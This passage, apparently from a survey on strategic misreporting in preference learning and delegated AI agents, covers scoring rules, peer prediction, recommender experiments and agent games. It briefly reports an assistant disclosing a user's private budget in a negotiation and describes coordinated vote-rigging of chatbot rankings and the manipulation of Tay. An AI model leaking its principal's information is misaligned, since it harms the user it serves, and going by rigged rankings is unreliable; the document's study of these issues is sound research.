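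Other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage exaggeration. Suppose a platform gives a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to those within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. Someone who believes the probability is 60% expects a weight of 0.3 if she reports 60%, but 0.6 if she reports 80%. Hao and Duan (2026) give this example in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, and also show that *Hedge*, a standard method that shrinks weights exponentially with error, rewards exaggeration. Methods that estimate the truth from the workers' own answers can reward agreeing with the majority.

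Regret here means the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the most accurate labeler. With $N$ honest labelers and $T$ rounds, it is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}},$$

so the average per round shrinks toward zero. With a plain average or a median, regret can grow in proportion to $T$, because neither learns who is most accurate. But the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With 100 labelers and weekly rounds, the bound is still 0.46 per round after nearly two years, while someone who always answered 50% would have an error of only 0.25. The actual regret may be much lower. In the 2024 simulations, it fell toward zero under the new rule but not under the average or the median. Both the labelers' opinions and the customers' preferences in those simulations were random numbers.

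The proof also assumes that labelers want as much weight as possible over time, but someone who wants to steer the model may be willing to give some up. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the labeler who reports certainty instead of 70% loses only about 2% of her weight per round. Losing weight in the last round doesn't matter to her, because she has no later rounds in which to use it. Her influence also depends on her share of the total weight, which the proof doesn't cover.

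The 2026 paper applies the rule to questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a road is congested. Drivers report their beliefs, and the platform later checks them against official road-sensor data. The regret bound is the same, and regret still grows only with $\sqrt{T}$ when the platform asks one worker per round. A more accurate newcomer can also overtake an established worker. If the established worker has ten times the weight, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the newcomer's average squared error is lower by 0.1, overtaking takes at most about 115 rounds in expectation. In the experiments, all workers started with the same chance of selection. The most accurate worker's chance rose to over 90% when everyone answered, and to nearly 80% when one worker answered per round.

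### Payments for careful answers

People who want to steer a model care about the result. A hired labeler may not, and she is tempted to click without reading. VCG doesn't help, because a person with no stake in the result gains nothing from careful work. If the platform later learns the right answer, it can pay for accuracy. But on questions of taste or judgment, it may only be able to check her answers against other people's.

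Paying labelers whenever they agree would lead someone with an unusual opinion to report the usual one. *Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, instead uses a labeler's report to forecast a colleague's report and pays her according to the forecast's accuracy. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be good or bad, and each labeler judges it correctly 80% of the time. Her colleague has a 68% chance of judging it good if she does, and a 32% chance if she judges it bad. The platform turns her report into one of these forecasts and pays her 1 minus the forecast's squared error. If her colleague is honest, her expected payment is 0.78 if she reports honestly and 0.65 if she reports the opposite.

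Honesty is only an equilibrium here, and the platform must know the probabilities. Other equilibria pay more. If every labeler always reports "good" without reading, each earns 0.90.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, doesn't require the platform to know the probabilities. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. She earns more for accurate predictions and for an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The score for her answer is

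$$\log\frac{\text{actual share who gave it}}{\text{typical predicted share}}.$$

If 30% choose the second answer but the typical prediction was 20%, those who chose it score 0.41. The other 70% chose the first answer, for which the typical prediction was 80%, so they score −0.13. Honesty raises a person's expected score because people tend to take their own opinion as evidence that others share it, and so expect others to underestimate how common it is. Honesty is again only an equilibrium, and the proof requires a large group whose members share the same starting beliefs and interpret their own opinions in the same way.

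Neither method stops someone who cares enough about the model. If the peer-prediction payments are in dollars, a false answer costs a labeler 13 cents on average. To deter someone who would gain $5 from it, the platform would have to multiply the payments by 39 and pay about $30 per answer. It could subtract a fixed fee to reduce that expense, but an honest labeler might then lose money whenever her colleague disagreed. In a large pool, 13 cents may be enough, since one labeler usually has very little influence on the model.

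### Wealth, collusion and minority views

VCG favours the wealthy, as do voting systems in which people pay to express strong preferences. If person 1 in the first example is rich and would pay 40 for option b, b wins even if a would do the others more good than b would do him. The designer can correct for this by counting person 1's money at half its value. Option b then scores 20 against 35 for a, and honesty remains the dominant strategy if the designer adjusts the charges to match. But the weights must depend on something people can't misreport, such as tax records. Giving everyone an equal budget of credits also removes the advantage of wealth, but people will spend credits carefully only if they can use leftover credits for something else they want.

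Many people would also struggle to say how much they would pay for a slightly funnier chatbot. Sun and colleagues avoid asking by putting all rewards on a common scale and assuming that a unit of reward is worth the same amount of money to everyone. If the members of a group of five care twice as much as this assumes, the group does best by claiming to have ten members.

Collusion is a more serious problem for VCG. If persons 2 and 3 agree to claim 40 each, a wins and neither pays anything, because a would still have won if either one had been absent. This works even if b is worth far more to person 1 than a is to them, as long as they claim enough. Person 1 could do the same without a partner by opening two accounts and claiming 40 for b on each. A platform can check identities and keep labelers from knowing who else is taking part. When a few hospitals share a model, fake accounts are easy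 to rule out, but secret agreements are not.

Rewarding accuracy can also penalize people for unusual preferences. Suppose 80% of customers like a certain style of answer and one labeler finds it insulting. If she reports her own taste as a probability of zero, her expected squared error is 0.8. Someone who predicts customers' tastes and reports 80% has an expected error of 0.16. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, she would have about one seventeenth of that person's weight after 20 rounds. She could keep her influence by predicting what customers like, but then the platform would never learn what she wants. She would score better under the Bayesian truth serum if more people share her view than others expect. A platform can also use accuracy weights only for questions of fact, such as road traffic, and count preferences separately on questions of taste.

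## Do people misreport in practice?

No published study appears to have measured whether labelers misreport to steer a model trained with RLHF. Theoretical papers usually assume that they do. Hao and Duan, for example, assume that labelers are selfish and may distort their feedback. The evidence comes from related settings, where people train music players and bargaining programs, vote on chatbots, or rank hospitals they want to work for.

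### Shaping one's own recommendations

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it, and kept 657 of them in the analysis. Each person listened in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip songs. The researchers told half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general public. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and the rest nothing. The songs were random throughout, so only the instructions differed.

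People who had heard about likes and dislikes used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. People who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to show the algorithm more of their taste.

The experiment found no clear sign that information about the algorithm mattered most to participants who expected to receive recommendations, as it should have if people were trying to get better ones. Some participants may simply have taken the information as a hint about how to behave. Cen and colleagues reply that people told about listening time used fewer likes and dislikes than people told nothing, although their instructions never mentioned likes or dislikes. They also suspect that people who train Spotify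 out of habit did the same here, even if they had nothing to gain.

Afterwards, the team asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. ChatGPT classed 47% of the replies as strategic, 28% as not strategic and the rest as unclear. The 47% is a rough average over ten rounds of sorting, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. Others ignored songs they liked because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones.

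These people want the algorithm to serve them well, and their wishes don't conflict with anyone else's. The thumbs-up resembles the mixed pair in the paperclip game, which the human makes to teach the machine even though she prefers two staples. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary people think about how a machine learns and act on it. Misreporting against others would require the same ability, but it differs from shaping one's own feed. Shaping one's own feed can still cause trouble for the platform. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) points out that if behaviour depends on the algorithm, data collected under one algorithm may be a poor basis for training the next.

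### Shaping other people's recommendations

Many platforms also use one person's clicks to predict what similar people will like. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, asked 100 people on the recruitment site Prolific whether they had ever tried to exploit this:

| Have you ever intentionally ... | Your own recommendations | Other people's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
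| interacted with content to affect | 68 | 20 |
| avoided content to affect | 62 | 20 |

In all, 32 people had interacted with content or avoided it to influence what others see. This is closer to the case of many principals, but the sample is small, and someone who did it once counts the same as someone who does it daily. The motives also differ from those in the theory. Of the 20 who had interacted with content, 16 wanted to promote creators they liked or supported. Of the 20 who had avoided content, eight wanted to keep something they considered harmful from spreading.

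Such behaviour can even help people whose tastes the platform overlooks. Suppose 90 readers rate a popular book 1, ten others rate a niche book 1, and all other ratings are zero. To cope with missing data, the platform keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings. It measures a pattern's strength by its *singular value*, which here is the square root of the number of readers, or 9.5 for the popular book and 3.2 for the niche one. If the platform drops patterns with singular values below 4, it discards the niche pattern and recommends the popular book to those ten readers too. Now suppose ten of the 90 also rate the niche book 0.9, although they don't care for it. The weaker pattern's singular value rises to about 4.1, so the platform keeps it, and everyone gets the book they prefer.

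Fedorova and colleagues proved a general version of this result and tested the idea on records from the book site Goodreads. They altered the data so that 80% of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers also added niche books, then trained a language model to recommend books. Recommendations for the niche readers improved, and overall accuracy hardly changed. No real readers coordinated, so the test shows what such a campaign could achieve if people joined it.

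### Paying to teach a machine fairness

The experiments closest to preference learning use the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, neither player gets anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to 24 proposals each, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 of the participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the other 103 people, but the two groups responded similarly to offers of $4 to $6.

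Participants gave up little by rejecting unfair offers. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or 0.6 cents on average. The later session promised 15%, which gave them a selfish reason to train a generous partner. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore told some participants that only other people would meet the AI, and these participants rejected unfair offers too. In 2024 the team reported five studies with the same pattern in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. People who had trained an AI kept rejecting more unfair offers in a later session, even after the researchers told them that their answers no longer trained anything.

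*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) used three further experiments to test whether this is the strategic behaviour that the theory predicts. The AI would now learn how to respond to proposals that participants or others made later. To earn as much money as possible, participants should have accepted unfair offers, taking the money and teaching the AI to accept low offers too. They rejected them anyway. They may have cared more about fairness than money, or not have been planning at all. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, Kool said that the team hadn't asked about motives and that participants might not have been thinking about future consequences.

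People who know they are training a machine answer differently than they otherwise would, and a developer who took their answers at face value would overestimate how much people normally pay to punish unfairness. But the participants weren't competing with other trainers for influence, and a wish to earn more doesn't explain what they did.

### Pranks and rigged rankings

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and within a day users had taught it to post racist remarks. Many people cite Tay as proof that users manipulate learning machines. Fickinger and colleagues distinguish three problems. Tay learned from people who knew they were talking to a machine they could influence. Its creators wanted it to imitate a normal person, while many users wanted entertainment. The users also disagreed with one another, and pranksters pulled Tay toward offensive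 jokes by sending many extreme messages.

Only the extreme messages resemble the exaggeration in the theory, in which a person asks for 37 degrees to get 25. They fit that description only if the pranksters sent messages more racist than the chatbot they wanted, and nobody knows whether they did. A prankster who wrote offensive messages because he wanted Tay to be as offensive as possible was reporting his preference accurately, so a strategyproof rule would not have protected Tay from him. The machine should have given his preference little or no weight. Flooding Tay with messages is a different problem, because it exploits a system that counts messages instead of people.

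Public chatbot rankings provide a clearer example of false comparisons. Visitors to sites such as Chatbot Arena see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that a coordinated group could often work out which model had written an answer, vote for its favourite regardless of quality, and change the ranking with a small share of all votes. A person who votes this way misreports which answer is better, and a developer whose sales depend on the ranking has a motive to organise such voting. The research shows that the attack is feasible, but it did not measure how many votes on such sites are false or whether labelers with no commercial stake behave the same way.

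### Misreporting when honesty is best

If people lied only when it benefited them, a strategyproof rule would be enough to get honest answers. Economists can check this in the systems that match students to schools and young doctors to hospitals. In the American residency match, graduates rank hospitals and hospitals rank graduates. A computer then applies to each graduate's first choice on her behalf. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, and the computer applies to their next choices. This continues until no rejected graduate has anywhere left to apply. Because hospitals don't make their choices final until the end, a graduate doesn't hurt her chances elsewhere by applying to her favorite hospitals first, so honesty is a dominant strategy for her.

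Many people still misreport. In 2018 Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek gave 1,714 medical students a matching task with money at stake, similar to the real match they had just gone through. Although honesty was the best strategy, 23% misrepresented their preferences. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found the same behaviour in real applications to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel. Applicants could rank a place with a scholarship and the same place without one as separate options. The scholarship came with no conditions, yet roughly a fifth of the applicants whose lists allowed a check ranked the unfunded place higher or left the funded one out. Weaker applicants did so more often, perhaps because they thought asking for money would hurt their chances, which it could not do under this rule.

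The economist Shengwu Li offered an explanation in 2017. In many strategyproof systems, a person can see that honesty is best only by working through what the others might do, case by case. Li calls a system *obviously strategyproof* if people can skip this step. This requires that, at the point where a person first departs from honesty, the *best* possible result of departing is no better than the *worst* possible result of staying honest.

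The shared thermostat that takes the median of three requests fails this test. Suppose one person wants 25 degrees. If she asks for 25, the others may both ask for 18, and she gets 18. If she asks for 30, the others may ask for 18 and 25, and she gets 25. If she compares those two outcomes, she may be tempted to exaggerate. To see that exaggerating doesn't help, she has to notice that, whatever the others ask for, asking for 30 never gets her closer to 25 than asking for 25 does.

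A thermostat that follows the lowest request can be obviously strategyproof if the dial starts at the bottom and rises until somebody presses a stop button. When it reaches 20, a person who wants 25 can press and get 20, or wait and get something between 20 and 25, so she doesn't need to think about the others. In Li's laboratory experiments, people chose their dominant strategy much more often under obviously strategyproof rules than under ordinary strategyproof rules designed to give the same results.

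Random dictatorship passes this test if the developer draws a labeler first and then asks only her, since she gets what she picks. It fails if everyone answers before the draw. Labelers would find the median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues even harder to understand, because its guarantee depends on statistical estimates and on features that the machine can set independently. A developer who adopts such a rule would also have to persuade labelers that it works, and the medical students had heard the same about the residency match for years.

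### Do the answers express preferences at all?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that labelers may have no settled preference to report, which is a more basic problem than dishonesty. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. People also make up preferences on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. If labelers do this, their answers are neither honest nor dishonest reports of a preference.

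The team searched two public datasets for people who had judged the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, it found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. It classed 57% of these as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences made up on the spot. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. One of them rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Across pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

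These inconsistencies don't cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. No one has demonstrated an effect this large from strategic misreporting by labelers.

However, it isn't clear which verdicts were right. Someone who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale itself. The wording comparison used only seven pairs of requests, and the team selected the 44 PRISM cases because the scores differed. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They reject the explanation that people weren't paying attention, because raters who had passed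 attention checks were still inconsistent.

Chatbot users may be less careful than paid raters. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to her question and asks which she prefers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, note that she knows her own question better than any hired labeler but has no incentive to choose carefully. They propose to detect careless users by taking the two answers from models of different quality. If $p$ is the share of people who prefer the stronger model's answer, a user picks it with probability

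$$\tfrac12 + \eta\left(p-\tfrac12\right),$$

where $\eta$ runs from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone fully attentive. If $p$ is 70%, an attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%. The developer then trains only on users with a high estimated $\eta$.

The model does not account for users' motives. Someone who always picks the answer with fewer warnings, whether sincerely or to steer the chatbot, may choose each chatbot about half the time. The filter would then discard her as careless, even though she read both answers in full.

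### How noise and strategy would differ in the data

Consistency checks can also err in the opposite direction and favour a labeler who exaggerates. The labeler in the section on misreporting has a slight preference, but she picks her favourite answer 98% of the time instead of 60%. When she sees the same pair twice, her two answers agree 96% of the time, compared with 52% if she is honest. Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into non-attitudes, made-up preferences, measurement errors and genuine preferences, and hers would pass as genuine.

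Repeating and rewording questions therefore can't separate strategy from sincere conviction. For that, a researcher has to change what the labeler stands to gain:

| Labeler | Sees the same pair again | Sees it reworded | Learns that her answers won't train a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Agrees with herself half the time | Agrees half the time | No change |
| Has no settled view | Often changes her answer | Follows the wording | No change |
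| Feels strongly and is honest | Gives the same answer | Gives the same answer | No change |
| Exaggerates to steer the model | Gives the same answer | Gives the same answer | Becomes less certain |

The music experiment used this design, since only half the participants expected recommendations. For RLHF, researchers could tell one random group of labelers that their comparisons will train a chatbot they will use, and tell another group that their comparisons won't be used for training. Each labeler should be in only one group, because people who had trained an AI in the ultimatum game kept their new habits afterwards. A difference between the groups still wouldn't prove that labelers misreport strategically, since people may also answer more carefully when their answers matter. To help separate these explanations, researchers could also tell some labelers that most others disagree with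 them. That would give more reason to exaggerate to labelers who want to move a compromise their way, but not to those who are only being careful.

A labeler can misreport strategically only if she knows that her answers shape a model and has some idea how. She also needs a rough sense of what the others will say, because that determines which lie would help. Finally, she has to care how the model behaves and believe that her answers can change it. A typical hired labeler meets few of these conditions. She may never use the finished model, doesn't see her colleagues' answers, and risks losing work if her own fail a quality check. For such labelers, carelessness and unsettled opinions are probably a bigger problem than strategic misreporting.

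Developers could change this unintentionally. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends showing labelers what the current model does between rounds of training, so that they judge its abilities correctly. It notes that this may also show them how their preferences influence what the model learns. The conditions are easiest to meet for organised groups with a stake in the result, such as single-issue activists, employees voting on their company's chatbot, or a few hospitals that share a model and know roughly what the others want.

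## What changes when several machines act for several people?

In most of the cases so far, people shared one machine. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify arrangements by whether they involve one human or several, and one machine or several. They expect that an arrangement with one owner and one powerful machine won't last long. Outsiders will want a share of the control, and the machine's creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have a commercial reason to sell copies, and rival teams will try to build their own.

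If one person has several machines that all maximise her reward, she still has no reason to mislead them. She and the machines share a single payoff, as in the one-human assistance game, so they only need to coordinate.

The problem is harder when each person has her own machine. The section on disagreement suggested that a person in this position has nothing to gain by misleading her machine. This is true only if other people's machines behave the same way whatever she tells hers. If they react to her machine, a false report can change what they do.

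### Two loyal assistants play Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose Ann and Ben each send an assistant to play for them, with these payoffs (Ann's first):

| | Ben's assistant swerves | Ben's assistant goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's assistant swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ann's assistant goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

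If Ann and Ben both report honestly, each assistant does best by doing the opposite of the other. In two equilibria, one assistant swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, each goes straight half the time, so they crash in one game out of four, and Ann and Ben each have an expected payoff of 2.

Now suppose Ann falsely tells her assistant that a crash is worth 2 to her. Her assistant then always goes straight, because that appears to give her 4 rather than 3 if Ben's assistant swerves, and 2 rather than 1 if it goes straight. If Ben's assistant knows this, it swerves, because swerving gives Ben 1 and crashing gives him 0. Ann gets 4 and Ben gets 1, so Ann gains by lying to her assistant even though both assistants are perfectly loyal.

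If Ben tells his assistant the same lie, both assistants go straight and both people get 0, so choosing what to report is also a game of Chicken. A lone liar gets 4 and the other person gets 1. If honest reports would bring 2 each and Ann and Ben can't coordinate, this game has an equilibrium in which each lies two thirds of the time and expects only 1.33.

Ann's lie works only if Ben's assistant learns about it and believes that she can't secretly withdraw the instruction. If Ben's assistant doesn't learn about the lie, it goes straight half the time, as before. Ann's assistant then gets 4 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 2, which is no more than honesty would have brought her. Whenever the other side's behaviour is fixed, an honest report makes Ann's assistant choose the best reply to it, so no lie can improve on that.

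Assistants may reveal their users' private information without consent. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints during a rental negotiation. A tenant who can pay 2,000 a month and expects her assistant to reveal her limit has a good reason to tell it that her limit is 1,700.

Visible instructions can also help someone who wants to be trusted. In a 2025 study by Erlei, described in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), experts who cared about their customers could out-compete selfish ones by delegating to a language model whose objective customers could see. When customers couldn't see the objective, they trusted the language models less than human experts.

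### Owners, managers and learning agents

Economists call this *strategic delegation*. Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten crediting Thomas Schelling with first pointing out, in 1960, the importance of being able to make firm commitments. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, applied the idea to contracts between company owners and their managers. If firms compete by choosing how much to produce, owners reward managers for output beyond what profit alone would justify, because an aggressive manager makes rivals cut back. If firms with differentiated products compete on price, owners do the opposite, because a manager who keeps prices high encourages rivals to do the same. When firms compete on quantity, owners stay closer to rewarding profit alone if costs are uncertain.

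A software agent can react to a rival's contract without seeing it. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each enter their preferences into a learning agent. The agents then play the same game many times. They minimise regret, so in the long run each does about as well as the best fixed action would have done against what the others played. Each agent adapts to what the others do without reasoning about their motives, so a user's false report affects the other agents through her own agent's behaviour.

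One of their examples is a market with two firms. Rescaled to whole numbers, the price is 120 minus the total output, and each unit costs either firm 60 to make. Each firm tells its agent a cost, and the agents settle on the equilibrium for the reported costs:

| Reported costs | Output of each firm | Price | True profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20 and 20 | 80 | 400 and 400 |
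| 45 and 60 | 30 and 15 | 75 | 450 and 225 |
| 48 and 48 | 24 and 24 | 72 | 288 and 288 |

A firm that understates its cost produces more, so the rival's agent produces less. When each firm chooses the understatement that earns it the most given the other's, the result is the last row, where each firm earns less than if both had been honest. Customers gain because the price falls from 80 to 72.

In other games, misreporting has different effects. In one game from Kolumbus and Nisan, a user has a dominant action, but the other agent's reply to it is bad for her. If she misreports, her agent plays an action it would otherwise reject, and the other agent's reply is better for her. When both users misreport, both do better than if both were honest, and her payoff rises from 2 to nearly 3. In a variant of matching pennies, where one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ,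 a user can raise her average payoff from 0.20 to 0.33 by understating one of her rewards. But when both users misreport as well as they can, each gets the same payoff as when both are honest.

### Why two kinds of auction swap places

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy for people who bid for themselves, because a person's bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays her own bid, so people bid less than the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found the reverse when learning agents do the bidding. Users gain by misreporting the item's value to their agents in second-price auctions, but do best to report it honestly in first-price auctions.

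Suppose two advertisers, Ann and Ben, use learning agents to bid in thousands of second-price auctions for the same kind of advertising slot. A slot is worth 0.40 to Ann and 0.50 to Ben. If both report these values honestly to their agents, Ben's agent soon learns to win every time, and Ann gets nothing. If Ann instead tells her agent that a slot is worth 1, it soon learns to bid above 0.50 and always wins. Every bid that Ben's agent might make then earns zero, so it has nothing more to learn from. Its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.50, with slightly more weight on the higher ones because a few of those won at the start. In a simulation with reports of 1 and 0.50, the average price was about 0.27, so Ann gains about 0.13 per slot even though Ben values the slots more.

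In a first-price auction, the winning agent keeps lowering its bid to save money until the other agent can win. The losing agent therefore keeps learning that higher bids are profitable, and its bids push the price up to nearly the value that the losing agent's user reported. The user who reports the higher value wins and pays roughly the other's reported value, so the users are in effect in a second-price auction, where honesty is a dominant strategy. If Ann exaggerates and reports 1, her agent wins and pays about 0.50 for something worth 0.40 to her.

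Kolumbus and Nisan prove the first-price result for two agents whose algorithms rarely choose actions that have done badly so far. The proof assumes that the pattern of bids settles down. The pattern did settle in the simulations, and they conjecture that the assumption is unnecessary for one common algorithm.

The result also depends on what users report. Advertisers often give their agent a budget instead of a value for each slot. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, prove that advertisers can then gain by misreporting in both kinds of auction. In their second-price example, two advertisers with budgets of 20 and 49 compete for four slots. If both are honest, the poorer one may end up with two slots, worth 42.1 to it, for 19.11. If it reports a budget of only 10, the only equilibrium gives it three slots, worth 72.1, for 10. The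 incentive to lie is weak when competition for every slot is intense.

Users may also pay each other's agents. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that in a second-price auction, the user who values the item most can pay the other users' agents small amounts so that they learn to bid zero.

### When several people pay the same agent

People may also try to influence a machine they share with others. In 1986 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied *common agency*, in which several principals each offer an agent money that depends on what it does. The agent then picks the action that pays it the most.

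In the VCG example, option b is worth 30 to one person (Carl), while option a is worth 20 to another (Dora) and 15 to the third (Eve). Carl will offer up to 30 for b, so Dora and Eve must together offer 30 for a. Dora could pay 20 and Eve 10, or each could pay 15. Every such split is an equilibrium in which the agent picks a, the option with the highest total value. Bernheim and Whinston showed that the agent picks the option with the highest total value whenever each person's offers reflect how much more one option is worth to her than another, and that everyone always has a best reply of this kind.

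The argument assumes that people know one another's values. If they don't, Dora has a reason to offer less than 15 and hope that Eve makes up the difference. If Dora offers 12 and Eve 14, Carl wins, although a is worth more to the group. Under VCG, Dora's payment would not depend on her own offer as long as a won, so she would have no reason to understate what a is worth to her.

Common agency describes a machine whose operator accepts payment for influence over it, such as a chatbot that advertisers pay to mention their brands. It doesn't fit the multi-principal assistance game, where the designer fixes in advance how much weight each person's preferences get and money isn't part of the machine's objective.

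### Misreporting by agreement

People can also jointly misreport to their assistants in a way that leaves nobody worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021).

Suppose Ann and Ben could put their assistants in slower cars. A crash would then be worth 0.5 to each person instead of 0, and the other payoffs would stay the same. Neither wants to switch alone, because a slow car always has to yield to a fast one. If both switch and tell their assistants the truth about the milder crash, they may do worse than before. In the equilibrium where neither assistant is sure to swerve, each now goes straight two thirds of the time instead of half, and Ann and Ben each expect 1.67 instead of 2.

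They should therefore tell both assistants to treat a crash as worth 0. The assistants then have the same payoffs as in the original game and presumably play it the same way. A crash is now worth 0.5 more to each person, and the other outcomes are worth what they were before. If the assistants each go straight half the time, Ann and Ben now expect 2.125.

The agreement is called *safe* because nobody has to predict which equilibrium the assistants will reach. Telling both assistants to swerve guarantees each person 3, but it would not be safe in this sense, because someone whose assistant would otherwise have gone straight while the other swerved gets 1 less. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) makes a similar point with a choice between Chicken and a payment of $5 to each player, where the better choice depends on how Chicken would turn out.

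Ann and Ben need a way to check each other's instructions, since either could gain by secretly sending a fast car. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies agreements that people can verify afterwards. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the agreement into the assistants' programs. The programs compute what they would do by default and switch to an outcome better for both if the default would be wasteful.

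These agreements don't restore honesty between a person and her assistant. If Ann had already convinced Ben's assistant that hers would never swerve, a safe agreement would preserve her advantage, because it guarantees only that nobody does worse than they would have without it.

### When machines ask a human first

A person who can't rely on what she told her machines can still supervise them. A machine is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it. Hadfield-Menell and others showed that a machine unsure what a person wants may do best to let her decide, because her decision contains information the machine lacks.

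*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends this idea to two machines. In one version, a machine defends a computer network against an attacker. It can take either of two actions itself or ask a human, who picks the better action with probability $p$. Suppose the right action has a value of 3 and the wrong one a value of 1, and the machine is 70% sure which is right. Acting alone has an expected value of $0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 1 = 2.4$, while asking has an expected value of $1 + 2p$. The machine should therefore ask if $p$ is above 0.7, which means the human is more likely to be right than the machine. If the human always chooses correctly, the machine should ask whenever it has any doubt, but asking a human who picks at random never helps.

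When both machines can ask the same human, the result depends on how their goals interact. If each machine's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, both ask when the human is reliable enough. But if they may be in a game where their interests conflict, as in rock-paper-scissors, a machine sometimes asks more often as the human becomes less reliable. This is probably because each machine has to randomise in such games, and its equilibrium odds depend on the other machine's payoffs as well as on how useful the human's advice is. A designer therefore can't assume that machines will ask a more reliable human more often.

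Dable-Heath and colleagues calculated these results for small games and didn't train any machines. They expect machines with more actions or more opponents to ask less often. They also point out that a machine that asks about everything is no longer autonomous.

### Machines that choose whom to represent

In all these cases, people or designers decide whom each machine serves. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, consider language models that make this choice themselves. Each runs a social media account and decides how much weight $w_i$ to give the views of each group $i$. Its payoff is

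$$\beta_A\sum_i a_i w_i \;-\; \beta_I\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}(w_i+w_j)^2 \;-\; \beta_D\times(\text{overlap with other accounts}),$$

where $a_i$ is the group's share of the population and $c_{ij}$ measures how much groups $i$ and $j$ disagree. The three $\beta$ values set how much an account cares about attracting attention, being consistent and standing out. A platform can influence them through its ranking rules.

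Suppose there are two accounts and two groups, which make up 80% and 20% of the population. With only two groups, the consistency term is the same for every choice of weights, so we can ignore it. If attention and standing out count equally, both accounts giving the groups weights of 80% and 20% is an equilibrium, and so is each account serving a different group. If attention counts twice as much as standing out, both accounts serve only the larger group. Adding a third account makes the 80–20 split an equilibrium again, because it increases competition for the larger group's attention.

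Wang and colleagues calculated such equilibria for groups defined by politics, region and personality, using language models trained to imitate each group. They count a group as excluded if its weight falls below 5%. Even the largest group can be excluded if its views conflict with the others', and groups of moderate size with moderate opinions keep their weight most reliably.

This result comes partly from the formula itself. An account that serves a single group is perfectly consistent, but the formula still penalises it for that group's disagreements with everyone else. Unusual groups therefore lose weight even when no account mixes their views with conflicting ones.

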